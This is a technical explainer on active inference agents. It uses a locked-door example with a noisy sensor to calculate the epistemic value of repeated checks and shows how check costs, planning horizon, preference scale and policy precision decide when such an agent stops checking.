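# Active inference agents that keep checking: information-seeking loops under noisy observation

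## Expected free energy and the example of the locked door

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent holds a probabilistic model of its world and picks actions that minimise expected free energy (EFE). The theory developed in neuroscience, largely through the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and researchers in robotics and machine learning now use it to build artificial agents. EFE is a score for a plan. The score is lower if the plan is likely to bring observations that the agent prefers, and also if it is likely to give the agent information about the state of the world.

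That credit for information makes the agent curious, which is usually an advantage. But when its sensors are noisy and every observation might be wrong, no number of observations makes the agent fully certain, so it always expects a little more information from another look. An agent that values information for its own sake may then keep looking when it should be finishing its task. A checking loop is a run of such looks that continues after they have stopped improving the agent's decisions.

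### Hidden states and noisy readings

The usual setting for these agents is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step the agent takes an action (hence "decision process"). The next state of the world depends only on the present state and that action (hence "Markov"). The agent never sees the state itself and has to infer it from observations that are more likely in some states than in others (hence "partially observable").

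Take an agent in front of a door, whose task is to get to the other side. The door is either locked or unlocked, and it stays that way throughout. The agent starts with a 50:50 belief and can do one of these things:

- Check the lock. The agent gets a reading, "locked" or "unlocked", which is correct 90% of the time whichever way the door is. Nothing else changes.
- Push the door. If it is unlocked, the agent is through. If it is locked, the push fails, and the agent dislikes a failed push.
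- Fetch the key. This costs a walk, but the key gets the agent through in either case.

Pushing the door also reveals whether it is locked, and more reliably than a check does. But unlike a check, which only produces a reading, a push has other consequences.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, write the agent's model of such a problem as

$$P(o,s\mid a)=P(s_0)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t}P(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(s_\tau\mid s_{\tau-1},a_{\tau-1}),$$

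where $s$ stands for states, $o$ for observations and $a$ for actions. At the door, $P(s_0)$ is the 50:50 starting belief and $P(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)$ is the 90% sensor. The last factor describes how the state changes, and for the lock it doesn't. (Strictly, the state also includes where the agent is standing and whether it has the key, but the agent knows both for certain.)

After each reading the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then rescales so the total is one. Suppose the first reading is "locked". The two products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for locked and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for unlocked, so the belief in "locked" rises to 0.9. A second "locked" reading raises it to about 0.988 and a third to about 0.9986. Each "locked" reading multiplies the odds on "locked" by nine, and each "unlocked" reading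 divides them by nine. The odds stay finite, so the belief never reaches one. The agent's residual uncertainty is the doubt that remains after the observations so far.

In larger models, exact updating takes too much computation, so agents approximate it by minimising variational free energy, which is a different quantity from EFE. Champion and colleagues explain that variational free energy is used to infer the state of the world, while EFE measures how undesirable a plan is. The door has only two states, so the agent can update exactly with Bayes' rule.

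### How a plan gets its score

An active inference agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution over observations, $p_C(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations that the agent prefers. Oddly, this treats wanting something as a kind of expecting it. The logarithm of the probability serves as utility, and only differences in utility matter. In a simulated maze in *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016), a reward had a utility of 3 and a neutral outcome a utility of 0, so the reward was $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the neutral outcome under $p_C(o)$. One attraction of this scheme is that preferences and information are both measured in nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural; one bit is about 0.693 nats), so an agent can add them without a conversion factor.

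At the door, the agent most prefers to observe that it is through and least prefers to observe a failed push. The two sensor readings rank equally between these, so the agent does not prefer a reading that the door is unlocked to one that it is locked. The example leaves the strength of these preferences open because much depends on it.

A plan, written $\pi$, is a fixed sequence of future actions. (The active inference literature says "policy", a word that means something else in reinforcement learning.) For a single future step, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give the score as

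$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}.$$

Here $q$ is what the agent believes or predicts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those predictions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. To compute epistemic value, or information gain, the agent works out how much each observation the plan might bring would change its beliefs, then averages those changes, weighted by the probability of each observation. Pragmatic value is the average log-preference of the same observations. For plans of several steps, implementations commonly score each step separately and add the scores.

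The same score has a second form:

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk is the gap between the observations the agent predicts and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the state, measured as entropy $H$. It is a property of the sensor, so for the 90% sensor it is 0.325 nats at every check, whatever the agent believes.

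The ambiguity term counts against noisy checks, but the risk term more than offsets this. Epistemic value equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. At 50:50 the agent predicts each reading with equal probability, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Subtracting the ambiguity of 0.325 nats leaves an information gain of about 0.368 nats. In the risk-plus-ambiguity form, the entropy is part of the risk term, which is lower when the predictions spread over observations that the agent likes equally. Both forms give the same total, and the noisy check scores better than an equally liked observation that carries no information.

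Once the agent has scored every plan, it draws one at random, with low-EFE plans more probable. A parameter called policy precision sets how strongly it favours the best plans. The agent carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then scores all plans again at the next step.

An agent may be unsure about the fixed parameters of its model as well as about the current state. The information it expects to gain about those parameters is called novelty. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues illustrate the difference with tea in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*. Whether there is milk in the cup is a question about a hidden state, while what milky tea tastes like is a question about the model. The door example involves no novelty because the agent already knows that its sensor is right 90% of the time.

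### Competing definitions

The literature has no agreed root definition of EFE. Champion and colleagues collect four formulations, ask whether all of them follow from one, and find two candidates for the root. The first is risk over observations plus ambiguity, as in the formula above. The other formulations can be recovered from it (two of them only as upper bounds), but nobody has yet rigorously justified it as a starting point. The second is risk over *states* plus ambiguity, which does have a justification, but the form with epistemic and pragmatic value does not follow from it.

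Noise is part of the difficulty because, with a noisy sensor, some preferences over observations match no possible preferences over states. Champion and colleagues describe a sensor that is right 60% of the time and an agent that prefers one observation to the other by 80 to 20. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which cannot be probabilities. This is a problem for a model that needs both kinds of preference at once. The door agent avoids it because it has preferences over observations only and its score is epistemic plus pragmatic value.

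The theory behind expected free energy (EFE) is still being revised. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) recasts planning with EFE as ordinary variational inference on a model with extra "epistemic priors", which supply the risk, ambiguity and novelty terms. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that these priors are not enough for proper planning. Without a further correction, the agent can count on lucky events that its own actions cannot bring about. In their three grid-world tests, agents with both the priors and the correction did better than agents that lacked one of them. These results don't change the calculation for a single check at the door, but they are a reason to be careful with claims about what "the" active inference agent would do.

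### Where the epistemic term came from

Friston and colleagues added the epistemic term to the theory in a series of papers between 2015 and 2017. They were addressing the dilemma between exploring and exploiting. An agent that always takes the option that looks best may never find a better one, while an agent that keeps trying things out never benefits from what it learns. Most of the older remedies that Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe add exploration separately, either by having the agent sometimes deviate from its best option at random or by giving a bonus to options about which it is uncertain. EFE includes the drive to explore in the objective itself, alongside the drive towards preferred outcomes. In *Planning and navigation as active inference*, Kaplan and Friston (2018) even wrote that the dilemma "is dissolved".

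An example from Friston and colleagues' 2016 paper shows the appeal. An owl that is unsure where a mouse is hiding should fly to a vantage point before attacking. A rule that sends it straight to the mouse works only if it already knows where the mouse is. Their simulations put the same problem in a T-shaped maze, where a reward lies in the left or right arm and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The agent starts in the centre, has two moves, and cannot leave a reward arm once it has entered. For the first 20 of 32 trials, it visited the cue and then went where the cue pointed. Because the reward had stayed on the same side since the first few trials, the agent eventually became confident enough to skip the cue and go straight to the reward.

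In this maze, the plan "go to the cue, then to the left arm" is attractive only because of the epistemic term. The plan fixes the second move before the agent sees the cue, so the agent predicts a reward and a loss with equal probability, as van Oostrum and colleagues calculate in their version of the task. The detour therefore adds no pragmatic value, but the epistemic term counts the information the agent expects to gain at the cue.

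The epistemic value term matters only when plans differ in how much information they are expected to provide, and in some models they do not. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) starts from the finding that in linear systems with Gaussian noise the term is the same for every action, so it cannot favour one plan over another. Under mild conditions, the term varies between actions again once the amount of noise depends on the state. In the locked-door example, the agent learns something about the lock by checking it but nothing by fetching the key, because the key works either way.

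### The agent that does not fetch the key

According to Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, an agent stops exploring once it is confident about the state of the world. It then has no more information to gain, so epistemic value is the same for every plan and the agent chooses by its preferences. This is correct for an agent with no uncertainty left, and it fits the maze, where the cue is perfectly reliable and one visit is enough. Even if one visit left some uncertainty, the agent has only two moves, which is too few for a loop.

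The door has neither safeguard. Suppose it is locked and the first three readings are all "locked". The agent now gives that state a probability of 0.9986, so a push would almost certainly fail, while the key would certainly work. A fourth check could not sensibly change the choice, since even an "unlocked" reading would only lower the belief to 0.988, which still favours the key. The decision-theoretic value of information has therefore fallen to zero, but the epistemic value is still slightly above zero, and it counts towards the score of the check but not the score of the key.

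If fetching the key leads checking in pragmatic value by less than that remainder, the agent checks again. The lead can be small, or even negative, when the agent scores only a few steps ahead, because the walk to the key comes first and the open door may fall beyond those steps. Replanning at every step makes repeated checking more likely. The plan "check once more, then fetch the key" may score best each time, but the agent carries out only the check before replanning, so it keeps postponing the walk even though each plan includes it.

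Bayes' rule guarantees that some doubt remains after every reading, but the agent won't necessarily keep checking. Another check provides less information as the agent becomes more certain, so even a modest preference for getting through the door can outweigh the value of checking again.

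## What one more noisy check is worth

The door agent's incentive to check again is the epistemic value of one more reading. That value is easy to calculate with two states and two possible readings, and it limits how far sensor noise alone can explain a checking loop.

### Deriving the information gain

Epistemic value is the average change in the agent's belief, and Bayes' rule gives a simple way to compute it. When a reading $o$ arrives, the agent multiplies its probability for each state $s$ by $p(o\mid s)/q(o)$. This is the probability of the reading in that state, divided by the probability that the agent had given the reading overall. The average change in belief is therefore

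$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s)}\left[\ln\frac{p(o\mid s)}{q(o)}\right]=\underbrace{H[q(o)]}_{\text{predicted reading}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{sensor noise}}.$$

The first term is how unsure the agent is about what the sensor will show, and the second is the ambiguity. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty about the reading that comes from not knowing the state.

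Information theorists call this difference the mutual information between state and reading, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) identifies epistemic value with it. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to model how people drive. Before overtaking, a driver may not know whether a car is coming up behind. The driver can't predict what the mirror will show, so the first term is large, and in daylight the mirror is reliable, so little is subtracted. The same glance is worth less in the dark because the mirror is less reliable, so more is subtracted.

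At the door, let $b$ be the agent's belief in "locked". It expects a "locked" reading with probability $0.9b+0.1(1-b)=0.1+0.8b$, so the gain from a check is

$$I(b)=h(0.1+0.8b)-h(0.1),\qquad h(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x).$$

Suppose the first reading is "locked", which takes $b$ to 0.9. The agent now expects another "locked" reading with probability 0.82. The entropy of that prediction is 0.471 nats, and subtracting 0.325 for the sensor noise leaves 0.146. If the readings keep agreeing, the figures continue like this (entropies and gains in nats):

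| "Locked" readings so far | Belief in "locked" | Residual uncertainty (entropy of the belief) | Entropy of the predicted reading | Ambiguity | Gain from the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.471 | 0.325 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.066 | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.010 | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 0.99985 | 0.0015 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.00027 |

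The gain in the last column never reaches zero, because the agent's belief $b$ never reaches exactly 0 or 1. For any $b$ in between, the probability $0.1+0.8b$ lies strictly between 0.1 and 0.9, where the entropy $h$ is higher than at either end, so the gain is positive.

This guarantee depends on exact updating. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), which examines agents built from neural networks, describes a case in which the epistemic term is strongly negative, so that maximising it would not promote exploration. The term can't be negative when the beliefs in the formula are related by Bayes' rule, as the door agent's are.

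### How fast the gain falls

The gain falls by a factor of about 2.5 after the first "locked" reading, 7 after the second, 8.7 after the third and almost exactly 9 after the fourth. Near certainty it is roughly proportional to the remaining doubt: if $\delta$ is a small probability that the door is unlocked after all, the next check is worth about $1.76\,\delta$ nats. Each further "locked" reading divides $\delta$ by about nine, and the gain falls with it. (The 1.76 is $0.8\ln 9$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings that an unlocked door and a locked door produce.)

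In real sequences, the value of the next check can rise as well as fall, because an "unlocked" reading moves the agent back up a row in the table. At a belief of 0.9986, the agent still has about a 10% chance of getting such a reading, which would lower the belief to 0.988 and raise the value of the next check from 0.0024 to 0.021 nats. If the first two readings disagree, the agent is back at 50:50 and the next check is worth 0.368 nats again. Averaged over everything the sensor might show, the first four checks are worth 0.368, 0.146, 0.083 and 0.041 nats, which is closer to halving each time than to a ninefold fall.

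The average total has a ceiling, however many checks the agent makes. Mutual information is symmetric, and Koudahl, van de Laar and de Vries (2023), in *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I*, write it both ways round. In the version with the states first, the gain is

$$I=H[q(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{q(o)}\big[H[q(s\mid o)]\big],$$

the entropy of the belief before the reading minus its average entropy afterwards. Over a series of checks, the entropy after one check is the entropy before the next, so the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is the starting entropy minus the average entropy at the end. Entropy can't be negative here, so an agent that starts at 50:50 can't expect to gain more than 0.693 nats from all the checks it will ever make. The first four already account for 0.639 of that.

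"Expect" matters in that sentence, because individual runs can exceed the ceiling. A "locked" reading followed by an "unlocked" one moves the belief by 0.368 nats in one direction and then 0.511 nats back. The agent's belief has changed by 0.879 nats in all, and it knows no more than it did at the start. Two readings in a row disagree 18% of the time, so this is not a freak event, but longer runs of evenly balanced readings become steadily rarer. (The ceiling also assumes that the lock stays as it is. A door that can relock keeps producing new uncertainty.)

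A noisier sensor offers less information at first. *Deconstructing deep active inference* finds that epistemic value decreases as observations depend less on the state. For a two-way cue like the one at the door, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) shows that the gain from one look rises to the full entropy of the belief as the error rate goes to zero, and vanishes at an error rate of 50%. The gain computed from the formula matched the average drop in entropy under the agent's own updating rule to within $10^{-7}$.

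A noisier sensor gives a smaller incentive to check, but the incentive lasts longer. If the lock sensor were right only 70% of the time, the first check would be worth 0.082 nats, compared with 0.368 for the 90% sensor. After one, two, three and four "locked" readings, the next check would be worth 0.069, 0.044, 0.023 and 0.011 nats. From the third check onwards, each check is worth more than it would be with the 90% sensor, and the fifth is worth about forty times as much. A long run of checks is therefore more plausible with a poor sensor than with a good one, though each check is worth little. The ceiling of 0.693 nats applies to both.

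If the door doesn't change, the incentive that sensor noise gives the agent to check again keeps shrinking. If an agent still checks after three or four agreeing readings from the 90% sensor, either it must score its other options at least slightly lower than checking, or something other than sensor noise must be keeping the incentive up.

### Residual uncertainty and ambiguity

An agent that values resolving uncertainty has less incentive to check the lock again as its doubt about the lock shrinks. The sensor is always noisy, but that noise is different from doubt about the lock and doesn't keep the incentive constant.

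Checking reduces the agent's residual uncertainty on average but doesn't change ambiguity, which is a property of the sensor. The two are easy to confuse in the door example because both are 0.325 nats after one reading. They match only because the agent starts at 50:50, so one reading makes it exactly as sure as the sensor is reliable. After a second "locked" reading, residual uncertainty falls to 0.066 nats while ambiguity stays at 0.325.

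The formula subtracts the ambiguity, which is constant, so ambiguity can't give the agent a reason to check the sensor. If the sensor breaks and shows "locked" or "unlocked" with equal probability, the agent is as unsure as it can be about the next reading, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. But the ambiguity is also 0.693 nats, so the gain is zero. An active inference agent that knows the sensor is broken has no epistemic reason to look at it.

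Low ambiguity doesn't guarantee information. A sensor stuck on "locked" has no ambiguity, but the agent already knows what it will show, so checking it provides no information. But reducing ambiguity often leads an agent to where it can learn something. In the foraging environment of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), observations fully reveal the food's hidden state at a food source and reveal nothing about it elsewhere. Ambiguity is zero at the food and at its maximum everywhere else, so an agent that minimises it heads for the food.

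Noise does attract curious agents of some other designs. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict its observations can end up watching a screen of random static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes this to confusing uncertainty from lack of knowledge with randomness that more data can't remove. An agent with such a bonus would have a reason to keep checking the broken lock sensor.

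Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, make the same contrast with an agent in a windy arena, where gusts disturb the measurements. An agent that maximises entropy goes to the windiest parts because uncertainty is highest there, while one that maximises information gain prefers the calm parts, because it can measure more accurately there and taking more measurements does not reduce the wind.

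### A cue that is always right

Van Oostrum and colleagues calculate the epistemic value of visiting the cue in the T-shaped maze, which is perfectly reliable. The agent starts at 50:50, so the first visit is worth the full 0.693 nats. After that visit, its belief in the correct side is exactly 1. No later observation can change that belief, so every remaining plan has an epistemic value of zero.

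Oddly, the agent only slightly prefers the cue before that first visit. Entering an arm also shows it which side the reward is on, with 98% reliability, which is worth 0.595 nats by the formula above. The probabilities that van Oostrum and colleagues give for the individual plans add up to about a 30% chance that the agent starts towards the cue and about a 27% chance for each arm.

A second look is worth exactly zero only if the cue is never wrong. If the cue were right 99.9% of the time, a second look would still be worth about 0.0065 nats, and at 90% it would be worth 0.146, the same as at the door. *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, which simulates a similar maze, says that an agent needs information-seeking plans only while there is "some residual uncertainty" about its situation. A perfect cue removes that uncertainty after one look, but with a noisy sensor and exact updating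 some always remains, so this condition can't serve as a stopping rule.

### When every action is equally informative

In linear-Gaussian models, another well-studied class, information gain stays above zero but still gives the agent no reason to check. The state in these models is a continuous quantity, such as a robot's position. Each new state is a linear function of the old state and the agent's control, plus Gaussian noise. Each observation is a linear function of the state, plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Engineers use these models widely because they can track the state exactly with a standard algorithm, the Kalman filter.

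In the simplest case, with a single number as the state and a sensor that measures it directly, the gain from an observation is

$$I=\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\Sigma}{R}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the agent's prediction about the state and $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise. The predicted position itself doesn't appear. An ordinary control pushes the state in some direction, which shifts the prediction but leaves its variance alone, so every action has the same epistemic value. Koudahl and colleagues checked this in a two-dimensional example by comparing a push of 1 along each axis with a push of 10. The gain was 1.386 nats both times.

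The same would be true of the lock sensor if it were always on. If the agent received a 90% reliable reading at every step, whether it stood at the door or went to fetch the key, each reading would still be informative, but the agent would have no reason to stay at the door to get one.

Koudahl and colleagues go further and conclude that linear-Gaussian agents that minimise the full EFE show no epistemic drive "under any circumstances". They include agents whose controls multiply the state instead of adding to it, even though such controls change the variance of the prediction and therefore the gain. They argue that when the EFE is written as risk plus ambiguity, the ambiguity is the same for every action (2.84 nats in their example), so only the risk can affect the choice.

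That claim seems too strong. Ambiguity doesn't favour the check at the door either, since the advantage there comes from the risk term. The same thing happens in one of Koudahl and colleagues' examples, where the agent can leave its state as it is or multiply it by 2, 3 or 4, and doubling gets the best score. When the score is split into epistemic and pragmatic value, doubling and leaving the state alone tie on pragmatic value, and doubling wins because its information gain is 1.79 nats against 1.10. The result is safest for controls that only shift the state, and it is quite general there. Because it concerns how the agent observes the state, it requires a linear sensor with fixed Gaussian noise.

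*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* gives a small example in which state-dependent noise makes one action more informative than another. The noise variance is $R(x)=1+x^2$, so the sensor gets worse with distance from zero. The agent believes it is at zero, and the variance of its prediction is 2 whichever action it takes. If it stays, the noise variance is 1 and the next observation is worth $\tfrac12\ln 3$, or about 0.55 nats. If it moves to $x=2$, the noise variance is 5 and the observation is worth only 0.17 nats. With constant noise, the two observations would be worth the same.

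The paper describes the sensor side of the problem as unexplored, but Kouw (2024), in *Planning to avoid ambiguous states through Gaussian approximations to non-linear sensors*, had already produced a similar preference with a different method. Kouw's robot has to pass a station that measures its distance and angle. The sensor noise is constant, but the measurement is a curved function of the robot's position, and the curve is sharpest near the station. Ambiguity is the same everywhere if the agent approximates the curve with a straight line, but rises near the station if the agent accounts for the curvature. Over 100 simulated runs, the agent with the curvature term took the widest detour and had the smoothest average path, while the agents without it lost track of the robot in some runs.

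In both cases the agent prefers places where its sensor works well, which is consistent with ambiguity lowering the value of an observation. This gives it a reason to go to those places, but it doesn't make the tenth reading there as valuable as the first.

The 2026 paper also tests its idea in a continuous version of the T-maze, with two agents that differ only in their noise model. The cue points away from the arm that both agents initially favour, and it lies on the way to that arm, so both set off towards it. The agent whose model includes the better reading near the cue learns that it is heading for the wrong arm and crosses over. The other agent, which treats the cue as equally noisy everywhere, stays in the wrong arm. (The paper's theorem covers a simpler model than this maze, so the simulation is evidence in its own right and not an instance of the proof.)

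When the cue was moved away from that path, the first agent's epistemic value still peaked at the cue, but its first move was in the opposite direction. It was planning only one step ahead, and the information's value of 1.72 nats was outweighed by a pragmatic incentive of 4.49 nats to move away from the cue.

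## How the agent weighs checking against acting

An agent that plans one step ahead adds up each action's epistemic and pragmatic value, and it checks again if the check has the highest total. With $I_a(b)$ for the information gain of action $a$ at belief $b$, and $U_a(b)$ for its expected log-preference, the condition is

$$I_{\text{check}}(b)+U_{\text{check}}(b)>I_a(b)+U_a(b)\quad\text{for every other action }a.$$

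The open-source Python library for active inference, *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), uses the same sum. Whether the agent checks depends on how the information gain compares with the scores of the other actions. It will check for a gain of 0.0024 nats if every other action scores lower, but not for a gain of 0.368 nats if another action scores 0.4.

### What a small cost does

Suppose for now that the only alternative to checking is an action that has a neutral outcome and gives no information, so it scores zero. Suppose also that checking is slightly unpleasant, and the agent likes a reading 0.01 nats less than a neutral outcome. It then keeps checking while the next reading is worth more than 0.01 nats. With the 90% sensor, the next reading is worth 0.021 nats after two "locked" readings and 0.0024 nats after three, so the agent stops after three.

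Strictly, it stops when one kind of reading leads the other by three, because contrary readings cancel. That takes 3.7 checks on average. Other costs give these stopping points:

| Cost of a check (nats) | 90% sensor: lead at which the agent stops | Average number of checks | 70% sensor: lead at which the agent stops | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never starts | 0 | never starts | 0 |
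| 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3.7 | 5 | 12.1 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 5.0 | 7 | 17.4 |
| 0 | never stops | – | never stops | – |

Any penalty for checking, however small, eventually makes the agent stop. Even at a millionth of a nat per check, the agent with the 90% sensor would stop at a lead of seven. The size of the penalty has more effect on use of the poorer sensor. The agent doesn't use that sensor at all at 0.1 nats per check, but at 0.01 nats it uses it about three times as often as the better one.

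If checking carries no penalty and no alternative scores better, the agent never stops, because the gain from another check never reaches zero. On a real computer, rounding would erase the difference after a lead of about sixteen, and the outcome would then depend on how the program breaks ties. The endless checking follows from an intended feature of the theory. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Friston and colleagues, 2019) describes information as having intrinsic value, so curiosity still drives an agent when no rewarding outcome is available.

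### Pushing the door is informative too

The door agent can also push the door, and pushing and checking differ in the information they provide as well as in how well they meet the agent's preferences. If a push reveals with certainty whether the door is locked, its expected information gain equals all of the agent's remaining uncertainty, which is more than a noisy check can provide at any belief.

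Suppose getting through the door has a utility of 3, a failed push has −4 and everything else has 0. When the agent thinks the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, a push is worth 0.693 nats of information and −0.5 in expected preference, or 0.193 in total. A check is worth 0.368, so the agent checks. An "unlocked" reading raises the value of a push to about 2.6, and the agent pushes. A "locked" reading lowers it to about −3.0, and the agent checks again.

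An agent like this soon gets through an unlocked door. At a locked door, if no better action is available, it pushes only if "unlocked" readings outnumber "locked" ones at some point. This happens in one run out of nine, and in the other eight the agent keeps checking.

If a failed push had a utility of only −3, the agent would push at once and learn about the lock that way. The agent therefore keeps checking only if a failed push is penalized more heavily, or if pushing is unavailable or uninformative (for example, the door might stick, so that a failed push reveals little about the lock). The penalty has to be substantial at the start, but not later. After three "locked" readings, the push provides 0.010 nats of information and the check provides 0.0024, so a failed push only has to be about 0.012 nats worse than a neutral outcome for the agent to prefer the check.

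### Short planning horizons

An agent that plans only one step ahead can keep checking even though the key is certain to work. Suppose that using the key takes three steps: walk to the key, walk back, and go through the door. The agent compares a check with only the first step of the walk. Both lead to neutral outcomes, but only the check brings information, so the agent checks, even though it gains just 0.0024 nats. If it dislikes walking even slightly, its preference for checking is stronger.

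A two-step horizon gives the same result, because the open door is still beyond it. With a three-step horizon, the agent goes for the key, because that plan now includes getting through the door and scores 3. A plan that begins with a check can't reach the open door in the two remaining steps, and removing all the remaining doubt about the lock would add only 0.010 nats.

For planning horizons longer than three steps, the result depends on how the model scores success. If being on the far side of the door is a preferred observation at every step, each step of delay lowers the score by 3 nats, and the agent sets off immediately. Delay carries no penalty if success counts only once, regardless of when it happens. In that case, with a four-step horizon, "check, then fetch the key" scores 3.0024 and "fetch the key now" scores 3, so an agent that replans at every step can postpone the walk indefinitely.

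Short planning horizons are an ordinary choice. In the version of the library that Heins and colleagues describe, the agent plans one step ahead by default and takes the most probable action. The default preferences are uniform, so if the user doesn't set any, the agent has only information to pursue.

The same shortsighted curiosity can be useful. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), Friston and colleagues put an agent with a one-step horizon in a small version of the T-maze, with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent can't foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese, but it visits the cue because the cue provides one bit of information (0.693 nats) and the arms, in this model, provide none. On the second move the cheese is one step away, and the agent takes it.

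Here the agent checks the cue because it values information, even though it doesn't plan far enough ahead to see that checking leads to the reward. This is safe because the cue is always right and, after one look, the reward is within the planning horizon. At the locked door, however, the sensor is noisy and the reward is three steps away.

The T-maze result also depends on the agent's preferences. If cheese and shock have equal and opposite utilities, entering an arm at random averages zero, and the agent goes to the cue first. With a utility of 3 for cheese and −1 for shock, entering at random would average 1 nat, and the agent would skip the cue.

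A short horizon can thus cause too little checking as well as too much. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) simulates a maze in which visiting the cue carries a short-term penalty. An agent that plans further ahead still visits the cue, while one that doesn't look beyond its next move avoids it and misses the later reward. Likewise, if a check carried a penalty of 0.4 nats, the door agent would push straight away and fail half the time.

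A longer planning horizon is also not enough to stop repeated checking. In the two-step T-maze of *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), an agent that minimises expected free energy (EFE) prefers to go to the cue and stay there, partly because EFE counts the second look as new information.

### The exchange rate between information and reward

The one-step condition adds nats of information to nats of preference, so the scale of the preferences fixes what information is worth. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes this explicit by building the preferences from a reward function $R$:

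$$p_C(o)\propto e^{\lambda R(o)}.$$

The log-preference of an observation is then $\lambda R(o)$, apart from a constant that is the same for every action. The score to maximise is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R(o)]+I$. Dividing it by $\lambda$ doesn't change which action comes out on top, and gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(o)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,I.$$

Multiplying all the log-preferences by ten therefore makes a nat of information worth a tenth as much reward. This moves the agent up one row in the table above. The penalty for a check rises from 0.01 to 0.1 nats, and the agent with the 90% sensor stops checking at a lead of two instead of three. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, only reward matters. Wei warns that if $\lambda$ is too low, the agent may be "distracted" by information.

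In an ordinary POMDP, where the agent maximises reward alone, more certainty generally means more value. When a bonus for information is added, learning also reduces the bonus still available, because the bonus is largest when the agent is unsure. At the door, the first reading cuts the value of the next check from 0.368 to 0.146 nats, and the agent has to make up the difference through preferred outcomes.

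Wei's main result is that the epistemic term can bring an active inference agent closer to the policy that earns the most reward. The proof assumes that preferences are strong enough for an observation to add more pragmatic value than it removes in epistemic value. Verifying this would require knowing the optimal behaviour in advance, so Wei suggests making the differences in reward large. The proof also assumes an information gain of at least 2 nats at every step. Learning the lock's state with certainty would provide only 0.693 nats, so the theorem does not apply to the door agent.

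A modeller can easily get the scale of the preferences wrong without noticing. Heins and colleagues' library takes preferences as relative log-probabilities that need not be normalised, so it accepts any list of numbers. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that researchers often reuse the reward signal of a reinforcement learning environment as the preferred observation.

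Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the choices of an agent that only maximises reward, but it can change those of an active inference agent, which also values information. If success is worth 1 nat, it counts about 2.7 times as much as the first check of the lock, while at 100 nats information about the lock hardly matters. Mixing units has a similar but milder effect, since a program that computes information in bits and preferences with natural logarithms overweights information by 44%.

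### Policy precision

The loops so far assume that the agent always takes the best-scoring action. In the more general rule, the probability of a plan is

$$q(\pi)=\frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the policy precision, or inverse temperature, as *Polyphonic Intelligence* (2026) also calls it. Unlike $\lambda$, it multiplies information and preference alike, so it can't correct a bad exchange rate. It only changes how reliably the agent picks the winner.

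The agent with a one-step horizon again chooses between a free check and the first step towards the key. With a precision of 16, the default in Heins and colleagues' library, the formula gives the check a probability of 99.7% when the agent's belief is 50:50. That probability falls to 91% after one "locked" reading, 58% after two and 51% after three. The agent therefore makes the useful checks almost every time and the nearly worthless ones about half the time. Under strict minimisation, it would make even the fourth check every time. The precision would have to be about 1,000 for the agent to make that check 92% of the time.

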